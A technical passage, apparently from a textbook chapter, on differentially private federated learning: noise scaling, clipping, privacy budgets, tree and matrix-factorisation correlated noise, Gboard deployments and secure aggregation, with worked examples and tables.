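The loss of 0.13 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 4.6$ is small compared with the 2.5 points a model lost when trained on a different source of text. The main drawback of private training was the extra computation, since processing 5,000 users per round took about 60 times as much work as the non-private run.

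The accuracies in the private rows are estimates. Training with thousands of users per round took a lot of computation, so the experiments used 100 users with the same noise on each parameter, and $\varepsilon$ was calculated for the larger cohort. In a check at a noise level of 0.012, the accuracy curves for 100 and 1,250 users were almost identical. If anything, the shortcut probably makes the private models look slightly worse than they would be, because averaging more users also makes the update less erratic.

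### How long the noise is

A list of $d$ independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length very close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If $m$ clients are expected in each round, the noise on the average update therefore has a length of about

$$\frac{zS\sqrt{d}}{m} .$$

For a million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is 1,000. With $z = 1$, the noise is as long as a fully clipped update when there are 1,000 clients, and a tenth as long when there are 10,000. The table gives the noise length as a multiple of $S$.

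| Expected clients per round | 1 million parameters | 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A model can still learn when the noise has the same norm as the update, because almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the update. With 1,000 clients, the noise along the update's direction has a standard deviation of only $S/1000$. The noise is also independent from round to round, so over $T$ rounds it accumulates in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, while steady progress accumulates in proportion to $T$. But small random changes to every parameter still raise the loss. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound on the training error in which the noise term grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

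In the Reddit experiment, the noise vector had a length of about 3.5 with 5,000 users and 14 with 1,250 users, compared with an $S$ of 15. With 100 users, $S = 20$ and $z = 1$, its length would have been about 230. McMahan and colleagues report that this much noise destroys the model's accuracy.

Larger cohorts also use more of the privacy budget, because each client joins more rounds. For a million users, $z = 1$ and 1,000 rounds, McMahan and colleagues calculated that $\varepsilon$ rises from 1.28 with 1,000 users per round to 3.06 with 10,000, while the noise falls by a factor of ten.

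The noise on the average depends on $z/m$, so an engineer can calibrate a large run with a small one. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, recommend training on non-private substitute data with about 100 clients per round and raising $z$ until accuracy starts to fall. The engineer then multiplies $z$ and the number of clients by the same factor until the accountant gives the target $\varepsilon$. For a next-word model trained on Stack Overflow posts, they found that $z$ could rise only to 0.01 with 100 clients per round before accuracy fell. Reaching $\varepsilon = 5$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ with a population of one million would take a $z$ of 0.855 and 8,550 clients per round. Recognising handwritten characters, an easier task, would need only 573 clients per round.

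### Twenty hospitals

A federation of hospitals cannot scale up in this way. In *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* (2023), Jiang, Zhong and colleagues divided 25,000 head CT images among 20 simulated hospitals and trained a network of about seven million parameters to detect bleeding, using 100 rounds and a $\delta$ of 0.01. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with bleeding higher than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

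| $z$ | $\varepsilon$ | AUC, 20 hospitals | AUC, hospitals split into sub-clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 90.9% | not applicable |
| 0.5 | 245.6 | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| 1.0 | 72.4 | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| 1.5 | 36.9 | 66.8% | 80.8% |

The model lost at least 20 points at every noise level and gained almost no formal protection. Even at $z = 1.5$, the 100 rounds have a total $\mu$ of 6.7, which would let an attacker tell whether a hospital took part with both error rates below 0.1%.

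A strong guarantee would need far more noise. For $\varepsilon = 1$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ over 100 rounds in which every client takes part, $z$ must be 37.3. With 20 hospitals, the noise on each parameter of the average would be $1.9S$, although the true average has length at most $S$. With 100,000 phones taking part in every round, the noise on each parameter would be only $0.0004S$ for the same $z$, and the total noise in a model with a million parameters would be about a third as long as a clipped update.

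The last column of the table shows Jiang and colleagues' proposed remedy. They split each hospital's data at random into several sub-clients, each of which trains and clips separately. Averaging more updates reduces the noise, and the AUC recovers to between 80% and 83%. They describe the privacy guarantee as unchanged, but the privacy unit is now a sub-client. If a hospital has $v$ sub-clients, removing the hospital removes $v$ updates and can change the sum by $vS$. Protecting the whole hospital as before would take noise of $zvS$, and dividing by $20v$ sub-clients gives $zS/20$, the same noise as in the original method. The higher accuracy therefore comes from weaker protection for each hospital. A sub-client guarantee may still be useful because it covers many patients at once, but a patient whose images fall into several sub-clients gets less protection than the stated $\varepsilon$.

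### Choosing the clipping length

The noise is proportional to $S$, so a smaller $S$ means less noise but discards more of what the clients learned. An $S$ that is too large can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, Xu, Hu and Kotevska (2025) raised $S$ by half without changing the privacy guarantee. The accuracy of standard private federated averaging fell from 40.8% to 26.1% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 32.1% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects.

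The right clipping bound $S$ is hard to guess because update lengths vary between tasks and change during training. In the six tasks that Andrew and colleagues studied, typical lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135, depending on the model, the data and the learning rate. McMahan and colleagues found that reducing $S$ to 7.9 after 4,885 rounds, and the noise along with it, gave a better model than keeping the earlier setting. Trying many values on private data would use up the privacy budget.

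Andrew and colleagues let $S$ adjust itself to the median update length. Along with its update, each client sends one bit, which is 1 if the update was no longer than $S$ and 0 if it had to be clipped. The server adds noise to the sum of the bits, divides by the expected number of clients to get a noisy share $\tilde b$, and sets

$$S \leftarrow S \cdot e^{-0.2(\tilde b - 0.5)} .$$

$S$ shrinks by 6% after a round in which 80% of updates are within it and grows by 10.5% after a round in which none are, so it can rise tenfold in about 25 rounds. Starting with a low value is recommended, since too high a value would add too much noise to the model in the first rounds.

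The bits are private information, so the accountant must count them too. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of $m/20$ on the sum of the bits. Subtracting 1/2 from each bit reduces its sensitivity to 1/2, and the squares of the two values of $\mu$ add up as in any composition. The noise multiplier on the updates, $z_\Delta$, must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{1}{z^2} = \frac{1}{z_\Delta^2} + \frac{1}{(m/10)^2} .$$

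With 100 clients and an overall noise multiplier $z$ of 1, the multiplier for the updates, $z_\Delta$, is 1.005, half a percent higher than $z$. With 20 hospitals, the same rule would require $z_\Delta$ to be 15% higher than $z$.

Adaptive clipping performed about as well as the best fixed $S$ on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a simple classifier for Stack Overflow posts, it scored 51.5 against 56.1 for the best fixed $S$, because very aggressive clipping worked best on that task. The tests used 100 clients and small amounts of noise, so the noise in the averaged update was realistic, but the runs had no meaningful privacy guarantee.

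### When clients differ

When updates differ in length, clipping shrinks the long ones more than the short ones and changes the direction of their average. If every update had the same length, clipping would do little harm, because it would shrink them all by the same factor and the server could compensate with a larger learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three clients and one parameter $x$. The clients' losses are $\frac12(x-4)^2$, $\frac12(2x-1)^2$ and $\frac12(6x+1)^2$. The total loss is lowest at $x = 0$, where the gradients are −4, −2 and +6 and cancel out. Clipping at 1 changes them to −1, −1 and +1, which sum to −1, so the model moves away from the optimum. It stops at $x = 0.5$, where the clipped gradients are −1, 0 and +1 and cancel out. The total loss there is 14.1, compared with 9 at the optimum. Neither further training nor removing the noise would correct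 this.

Clipping can also help. Suppose each of these clients trains to its own best value before reporting. The best values are 4, 0.5 and −0.17, and plain federated averaging settles at their mean, 1.44. Clipping the updates at 1 limits the influence of the client at 4, so the model settles at 0.67, closer to the optimum. Andrew and colleagues found that clipping without noise improved accuracy on three of their six tasks.

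Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in real networks by clipping updates to half their average length without adding noise. They trained on handwritten digits, with 500 images per client. When every client had a similar mix of digits, clipping lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, by 0.19 points. When most of each client's images were of just two digits, accuracy fell by 3.60 points. ResNet-18, a more recent design, lost 0.02 and 0.10 points in the same two settings, because the lengths of its updates varied less from client to client.

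ResNet-18 is also the larger model, with 11.1 million parameters to AlexNet's 3.3 million, and noise degraded it more. In a private run on the digits, it lost 3.76 points to noise at $\varepsilon = 5$, while AlexNet lost only 0.16 points at the stricter $\varepsilon = 1.5$. An engineer therefore wants a network that leads clients to produce similar updates but has as few parameters as possible.

Adaptive clipping does not remove the bias from clipping. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) contains an example in which clipping at a fixed quantile, such as the median, leaves a permanent error. Changing the quantile gradually during training can control this error. In the private version, a higher quantile also adds more noise, because the noise is proportional to the clipping length.

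### Record-level noise inside each client's training

Institutions that each hold many records, such as hospitals, can protect individual records instead of the whole institution. Each hospital runs DP-SGD on its own data. At every local step, it draws a random batch, computes a gradient for each record, clips each gradient to length at most $C$, averages them, adds noise and updates its copy of the model. After several steps, it sends its model to the server, which averages the hospitals' models as usual.

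The noise is now divided by the number of records in a batch. With a batch of 500 records, the noise on each parameter of the average gradient is $zC/500$, and averaging over 20 hospitals reduces its effect by a further factor of about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5. A small federation can therefore reach a useful $\varepsilon$ if its members have enough records.

*Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* notes that the record-level guarantee does not depend on how many hospitals take part, because a record affects only its own hospital's messages and whatever the server computes from them. The paper trains classifiers of brain recordings (EEG) with this guarantee. Its accounting, based on Gaussian differential privacy, needs five to six times less noise than the closest earlier method, which used advanced composition.

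Zhang and colleagues object that adding noise at every local step seems unnecessary and hurts accuracy, since the intermediate models never leave the client. But clipping only the final update would limit the whole client's influence without isolating one record's contribution. Clipping each record's gradient at each step avoids having to trace how a record used in an early step influences every later step.

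Record-level privacy is recommended for federations with few clients and large datasets, such as hospitals that share an image classifier. It is considered insufficient for a phone keyboard, because one person supplies many records. The same problem affects a hospital patient with many admissions. Record-level noise also leaves facts about the hospital as a whole largely exposed, such as an unusually high rate of a certain infection among its patients.

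### Clients with different budgets

When clients accept different values of $\varepsilon$, standard client-level training must give everyone the strictest budget. Xu, Hu and Kotevska instead group clients by budget and add to each group's sum only the noise that its strictest member requires. The server then combines the noisy sums.

They also choose how often to sample each group. Clients with stricter budgets take part less often, which reduces the noise they need. In one experiment with 6,000 clients, a third had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, a third 1.5 and a third 3, and the sampling rates were 0.69%, 1.89% and 3.42% per round, respectively. The table gives accuracies for that experiment, which used pictures of clothing, and for two others. The house-number experiment used the same budgets, and the CIFAR-10 experiment used 2, 6 and 12.

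| Method | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 79.0% | 84.1% | 56.4% |
| Strictest budget for everyone | 71.9% | 40.8% | 32.1% |
| Separate noise for each group | 74.0% | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| Separate noise and chosen sampling rates | 75.8% | 71.1% | 38.8% |

The last row also includes a step in which the server deletes the smallest 10% to 30% of the entries in each noisy sum, but this added only 0.4 points on average. Most of the gain came from the sampling rates, and it relies on a stated $\varepsilon$ that is too low as a limit on what the server can learn. The threat model includes the server as a possible attacker, but the server does the sampling and knows who took part.

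*Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to record-level noise. Each client sets its noise according to its own $\varepsilon$, its number of records and how often the server will select it. The server chooses the selection probabilities that minimise a bound on the training error. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 10% over existing selection methods. However, the noise formula adds more noise than necessary. For 125 Gaussian releases with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the composition theorem behind it gives a noise multiplier of 107, but 41.7 is enough. Exact accounting would reduce the noise for every selection method, and might narrow the accuracy gap between them.

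Neither method's guarantee covers a client's choice of budget, which can itself reveal private information. Xu, Zhang and Huang motivate their method with a patient who chooses a strict budget because of a sensitive medical condition, so the choice is evidence of the condition. The theorem that Xu, Hu and Kotevska use to combine groups assumes that the division into groups does not depend on the data. Individual budgets also reduce fairness. In the clothing experiment, clients with the loosest budget took part five times as often as those with the strictest. If people with rare conditions prefer strict budgets, the model will learn least about them.

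### Fine-tuning small adapters

The length of the noise vector grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so an engineer can reduce it by training fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights of a model pretrained on public data. For an $m \times n$ weight matrix, it trains only two thin matrices, $B$ ($m \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times n$), and adds their product $BA$ to the frozen matrix. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about a million weights, but with $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ have 16,384 entries in total, so noise with the same standard deviation on each entry forms a vector an eighth as long.

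*Training Large-Vocabulary Neural Language Models by Private Federated Learning for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2022) combined LoRA with partial updates of the word embedding table, among other techniques, and reached accuracy parity on phones.

Averaging LoRA factors separately across clients can give the wrong update, because the product of averages generally differs from the average of products. Suppose one client has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, and another has $B = -1$ and $A = -1$. Both updates add 1 to the frozen weight, but if the server averages the factors separately, both averages are 0 and so is the combined update. Noise makes this worse, since the noise on each factor is multiplied by the other factor and by the other factor's noise.

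Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, compare three ways of dealing with this. FedLoRA averages the factors separately and adds noise to both. FFA-LoRA freezes $A$, so the server averages only $B$. Their method, FedPower, multiplies each client's factors together, clips and averages the products, and then splits the average into two new factors, adding noise during the split. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on four text-classification datasets divided among six clients. A trusted server added the noise. The table shows the average accuracy at each record-level $\varepsilon$, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

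| Method | No noise | $\varepsilon = 9$ | $\varepsilon = 6$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLoRA | 88.0% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| FFA-LoRA | 88.8% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| FedPower | 89.5% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 85.2% |

FedPower loses 4.3 points at $\varepsilon = 3$, and its lead over FFA-LoRA shrinks from 1.6 points at $\varepsilon = 9$ to 0.2 at $\varepsilon = 3$. FFA-LoRA freezes one factor, which reduces flexibility but leaves fewer parameters that need noise, and this matters more as the noise grows.

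FedPower's privacy accounting also has a gap. The proof assumes that a record has one chance per round of entering a batch, but each client draws a new batch for every local step, so a record has ten chances in ten local steps. Unless clients take only one step per round, the true $\varepsilon$ may be higher than reported. The accuracies would then correspond to a weaker privacy guarantee than the one in the column headings.

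## Federated training without random sampling of clients

The $\varepsilon$ of 4.6 in the Reddit experiment holds only if the server picks every user independently, with the same probability, in every round. Sampling this way is easy when all the posts are stored on one company's computers. A server that trains on real phones has to wait for them to connect, and a phone connects only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network.

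The phones that contribute to training are far from a random sample. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model that Google trained for Gboard, its phone keyboard, with 6,500 phones per round for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at least once in that time, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Phones that were often available, or available at hours when few others were, had a better chance of being chosen.

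Without random sampling of clients, an engineer cannot claim the reduction in privacy loss that sampling provides, because it requires every client to have a known, uniform probability of being chosen. Losing this reduction weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose 6,500 phones take part in each round, a full pass through the population takes 650 rounds, and the server adds fresh noise in each round with a multiplier of 7. If each phone's round were random and hidden, the formula of Ertan and van Dijk would limit any membership inference attack to 50.2% accuracy after three passes. If the attacker may know the rounds, the Gaussian differential privacy parameter $\mu$ is $\sqrt{3}/7$, or about 0.25, and the limit rises to 54.9%. Restoring the 50.2% limit by adding noise alone would require a multiplier of about 140.

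### Noise on a binary tree

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, proposed a method whose privacy guarantee does not rely on random sampling. The method, differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader (DP-FTRL), is named after an older optimisation algorithm. It uses the fact that training depends on running sums. With plain averaging, the model after round $t$ is the starting model plus the sum of all $t$ average updates. If the server adds independent noise every round, the variance of the noise in the model grows in proportion to $t$. Noise that is correlated between rounds can partly cancel in the sum.

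Kairouz and colleagues use a binary tree whose leaves are the training rounds. For eight rounds, the tree has eight leaves, four nodes for the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, two nodes for rounds 1–4 and 5–8, and a root for rounds 1–8. Each of the 15 nodes holds the sum of the updates from its rounds, plus independent Gaussian noise. To get a running sum, the server adds up the fewest nodes that cover exactly the rounds so far.

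An update sent in round 3 enters four nodes: 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. It changes each node by at most the clipping length $S$, and so the whole tree by at most $\sqrt{4}\,S = 2S$. With fresh noise, the same update changes only one released sum, by at most $S$. For equal privacy, the noise in each node therefore needs twice the standard deviation of fresh noise, or four times the variance. The table compares the noise variance in each running sum if each phone takes part once, in units of the variance of one round's fresh noise.

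| After round | Nodes the server adds up | Variance, fresh noise | Variance, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 8 | 4 |

The number of noise terms in a running sum equals the number of ones in the binary form of the round number, so round 7 (111) has three and round 8 (1000) has one. Over eight rounds, the tree's variance is mostly higher than that of fresh noise. But the number of nodes an update enters and the maximum number of noise terms in a running sum both grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With 1,024 rounds, an update enters 11 nodes and a running sum has at most 10 noise terms, so the variance never exceeds 110, while the variance of fresh noise reaches 1,024.

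The server can also reduce the noise by combining estimates from the tree. After round 2, node 1–2 gives an estimate of the sum over the first two rounds with variance 4, and adding leaves 1 and 2 gives a second estimate with variance 8. Averaging them with weights 2/3 and 1/3 lowers the variance to about 2.7. This is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

The tree's privacy guarantee covers all its nodes together, so it holds against an attacker who sees the model after every round, whatever order the phones arrive in. In tests on images and on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow, Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD without privacy amplification from sampling. When DP-SGD had amplification, it was more accurate than DP-FTRL at small $\varepsilon$ but less accurate at moderate to large $\varepsilon$. With larger batches,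 which required modestly more computation, DP-FTRL also matched amplified DP-SGD at small $\varepsilon$.

### From trees to matrices

The tree is one of many ways to make noise cancel. With two rounds, the server could add noise $z_1$ in round 1 and $z_2 - \frac12 z_1$ in round 2, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent. Half of the first round's noise then cancels, leaving $\frac12 z_1 + z_2$ in the model after round 2. This weakens privacy somewhat, since the second noisy update now reveals information about $z_1$ and therefore about the first update. To keep the same privacy guarantee, the variance of $z_1$ and $z_2$ must rise from 1 to 1.25. The noise variance in the model is 1.25 after round 1 and 1.56 after round 2, compared with 1 and 2 when each round uses independent noise.

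Matrix factorisation covers all such schemes. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the summed updates of each round, and let $A$ be the square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the rows of $AX$ are the running sums. The engineer writes $A$ as a product $BC$. The server adds independent noise $Z$ to $CX$ and multiplies the result by $B$:

$$B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ = A(X + C^{-1}Z) .$$

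The last form shows what the server does in practice, which is to add the correlated noise $C^{-1}Z$ to the updates as they come in. In the two-round example,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Column $t$ of $C$ determines how an update from round $t$ spreads over the noisy release, so the length of the longest column gives the sensitivity. Here the first column has length $\sqrt{1.25}$. The rows of $B$ determine how much noise ends up in each running sum. With fresh noise, $C$ is the identity matrix and $B = A$. For the tree, $C$ has one row per node, with ones at the rounds the node covers.

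An engineer can then search for the $B$ and $C$ that give the least noise. In the two-round example, both are the square root of $A$, the matrix that gives $A$ when multiplied by itself. With the same choice for eight rounds, the variance of the running sum rises from 1.7 after round 1 to 3.0 after round 8, while the tree's variance ranges from 4 to 12. For 1,024 rounds, the largest variance is about 11, a tenth of the tree's.

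Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, prove that this sensitivity calculation remains valid in training, where each update depends on the earlier noisy models. The proof relies on the noise being Gaussian and does not carry over to every kind of noise. Less noise in the running sums doesn't by itself prove that the trained model will be better. For linear regression, Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, proved that correlated noise gives a lower final error than independent noise, by an amount that depends on the shape of the data.

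### Keeping the noise in memory

To cancel old noise, the server has to store it. The best general factorisations use the noise from every earlier round, and each round's noise has one number per model parameter. Banded factorisation sets all entries of $C$ to zero except those near the diagonal, so the server stores noise from only as many past rounds as the band is wide. According to *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024), useful bands are still hundreds of rounds wide. For a model with 6.4 million parameters at four bytes each, storing the noise for a band of 400 rounds takes about 10 gigabytes.

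Their buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism typically keeps four buffers, which would take about 0.1 gigabytes for the same model. Each buffer is a fading total of past noise. In every round, the server draws fresh noise, subtracts a weighted sum of the buffers from it, and uses the result as that round's noise. It then multiplies each buffer by a decay factor between 0 and 1 and adds the noise it has just used. This cancels recent noise more strongly than older noise.

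BLT is only slightly less accurate than the banded method. On next-word prediction with Stack Overflow posts, over 2,052 rounds and at $\varepsilon = 2$, the banded method reached 23.21% accuracy, BLT with three buffers 23.13% and an improved tree method 22.54%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the banded method and BLT both reached about 24.9%, and the tree method 24.5%. BLT is also less sensitive to planning errors. The banded method needs the number of rounds and the spacing between a phone's contributions in advance, and its results quickly get worse if the real spacing is shorter than planned.

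### Limits on how often a phone takes part

If a phone takes part in several rounds, the sensitivity is the length of the sum of the corresponding columns of $C$, which depends on how far apart the rounds are. In the eight-round tree, a phone that joins rounds 1 and 5 contributes once to each of six nodes and twice to the root, so its squared effect is $6 + 2^2 = 10$, in units of $S^2$. A phone that joins rounds 1 and 2 contributes once to each of two leaves and twice to each of three larger nodes, so its squared effect is $2 + 3 \times 2^2 = 14$. The guarantee has to cover the worst pattern that the rules allow, so requiring a gap of at least four rounds reduces the noise needed by 15%. With fresh noise, two contributions have a squared effect of 2 whatever the gap.

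The conference version of the paper by Kairouz and colleagues did not account for one user contributing several times to the same internal node. For training with many passes over the data, their later correction raised the $\varepsilon$ at which DP-FTRL overtakes DP-SGD with the discount from random sampling.

The privacy loss depends on the most rounds any phone can join and the minimum gap, in rounds, between its contributions. Google enforces the gap with a timer on each phone. After contributing, a phone cannot take part again for a fixed period, such as 48 hours. The number of rounds that fit into this period depends on how fast training runs, so engineers learn the exact gap only after training. The gap cannot exceed the total number of phones divided by the number that take part in each round, and a timer that is too long could leave the server without enough eligible phones.

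### The Gboard models

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty models trained with tree noise. The models are small recurrent networks, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, that suggest the next word or rank candidate words during typing. Most of the runs used at least 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7, so differences in privacy among them come from the number of rounds and the participation limits.

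The paper measures privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter $\rho$ equals $\mu^2/2$ for Gaussian noise. The table converts $\rho$ to $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ using the exact condition for a Gaussian release. The privacy unit is a device and all the data it holds. The last column gives the change in next-word suggestion accuracy in live tests, relative to the model previously in use.

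| Next-word model | Phones (millions) | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | Smallest gap in rounds | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 | 5.4 | +0.5% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 | 6.2 | +0.3% |
| German | 3.24 | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 | 6.4 | +12.5% |
| English, India | 7.72 | 1,290 | 6 | 170 | 1.14 | 10.4 | +0.4% |
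| English, US | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 | 11.2 | +0.1% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 | 13.7 | +7.8% |

The German model and the model for Portugal replaced simple tables of word frequencies, which explains their large gains. The models for Brazil, India and the US replaced neural networks trained without differential privacy and were slightly more accurate, though users picked the US model's suggestions 0.4% less often. The Spanish model replaced an earlier private model with a $\rho$ of 0.81, which McMahan and Thakurta (2022) had announced in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*. The earlier model's 24-hour timer gave a gap of 313 rounds. The new model's 144-hour timer raised the gap to 526 and accounts for most of the improvement.

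The model for Portugal has the weakest guarantee. Its $\varepsilon$ of 13.7 is above the rule of thumb of 10, which is itself lenient, and its $\mu$ of 1.93 is well above the value of 1 that Dong and colleagues consider borderline. This guarantee allows an attack that detects 35% of participating phones while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Scheduling can only partly fix this. With 830,000 phones and 6,500 per round, using every phone once takes 128 rounds, so 530 rounds use some phones at least five times even under a perfect schedule. The US model's $\varepsilon$ of 11.2 was avoidable. A second version with a 144-hour timer and 1,360 rounds had an $\varepsilon$ of 4.5 and nearly the same accuracy. Google trained that version with secure aggregation, which made it notably slower.

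These values leave out the privacy loss from what Xu and colleagues call a modest amount of tuning. They also apply only to phones that follow the timer.

### Choosing the schedule after the data arrives

The newest figures come from a system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026. Phones upload encrypted training data once, and programs inside trusted hardware on Google's servers do the training. Because all the data is uploaded before training starts, the program can use every phone's data equally often and space the uses of each phone's data as far apart as possible.

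For an English model with 6,500 phones per round, each phone contributed up to eight times over 5,000 rounds of the old system, at least 561 rounds apart. With 11.8 million uploads in the new system, each phone contributed at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The new system met a $\rho$ of 0.232 with a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54 for the same $\rho$. The noise required jumps with each additional contribution per phone, so Daly and colleagues advise choosing the number of rounds just below such a jump.

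The best model from the new system had a $\rho$ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in production. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, these correspond to $\varepsilon$ values of about 4.1 and 7.5. The new model's $\mu$ is 0.66, so an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-participants can detect at most 4.7% of participants. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks, compared with two months for the production model.

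Even this system does not claim the lower $\varepsilon$ that random sampling would allow, because the company that runs the training can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though it cannot read them. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or having the program fetch more than it needs and secretly use only some of them. Either method would hide which rounds used each phone's upload and lower the provable $\varepsilon$ for the same noise.

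## Who adds the noise

In the client-level private version of federated averaging, the server receives every client's clipped update, sums them and then adds noise. The accountant's $\varepsilon$ limits what anyone can learn from the noisy sum, but the server has already seen the exact updates. Clients who do not trust the server can add noise before sending their updates. This can greatly reduce accuracy, and engineers use cryptography or special hardware to avoid most of the loss.

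### Three arrangements for 1,000 clients

Suppose 1,000 clients each send one update, clipped to length $S$, and an engineer wants $\varepsilon = 1$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for this single release. Whatever the attacker sees must then contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at least $3.73S$.

Under central differential privacy, a trusted server adds this noise to the sum. Outsiders see only the noisy result, but the server receives all 1,000 exact updates, and anyone who breaks into it can see them.

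Under local differential privacy, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of $3.73S$ to its own update, so it needs to trust only the software on its own device. But the variances of the 1,000 independent noise draws add up, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000} \times 3.73S$, or $118S$, about 32 times as much as with a trusted server.

Under distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the noise, $3.73S/\sqrt{1000} = 0.118S$, so that the noise in the sum is $3.73S$. One share hides almost nothing, because a server that saw a single message could tell a full-length update from an update of zeros with both error rates at about 1 in 100,000. The clients therefore send their messages through secure aggregation, so the server learns only the sum.

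| Who adds noise | Noise per client | Noise in the sum | Noise in the average | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | none | $3.73S$ | $0.0037S$ | every exact update |
| Each client, enough for itself | $3.73S$ | $118S$ | $0.118S$ | every noisy update |
| Each client, a share | $0.118S$ | $3.73S$ | $0.0037S$ | only the noisy sum |

With local noise, reducing the noise in the average to $0.0037S$ would take a million clients. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) also describes a compromise, the shuffle model, in which an intermediary shuffles the clients' noisy messages before the server sees them. The sum of the messages reveals strictly less than the shuffled list.

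Noise added by clients hides the content of a client's update from the server, but it cannot hide that the client took part, since the two exchange messages. The figures above apply to distinguishing a client's true update from an update of zeros. Making any two updates equally hard to tell apart takes twice the noise.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

Before sending their updates, the clients agree on random numbers, called masks, that add up to zero. Suppose three phones, belonging to Ana, Ben and Carla, hold the numbers 12, 7 and 30. They calculate modulo 100, adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its number and the other subtracts. Ana and Ben share 58, Ana and Carla 91, and Ben and Carla 25.

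- Ana's phone sends 12 + 58 + 91 = 161, which becomes 61.
- Ben's phone sends 7 − 58 + 25 = −26, which becomes 74.
- Carla's phone sends 30 − 91 − 25 = −86, which becomes 14.

The server adds 61, 74 and 14 to get 149, which is 49 modulo 100, the correct sum of 12, 7 and 30. Nobody can learn anything about Ana's number from her message alone, because the message is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 99 whatever her number is.

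This perfect hiding requires a finite set of values that wraps around. Without wrapping, a mask between 0 and 99 would sometimes reveal something about the phone's number. For example, a message of 3 would mean that the number was at most 3. No mask can be spread evenly over all the real numbers, so secure aggregation works with whole numbers modulo some $m$.

If Carla's phone loses its connection before sending, the other two messages add up to 35 instead of 19, because the masks that Ana and Ben share with Carla no longer cancel. Practical protocols let the remaining phones help the server remove a missing phone's masks. They also need a safeguard against a server that falsely claims a phone dropped out so that it can unmask a message it has already received.

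### What an exact sum reveals

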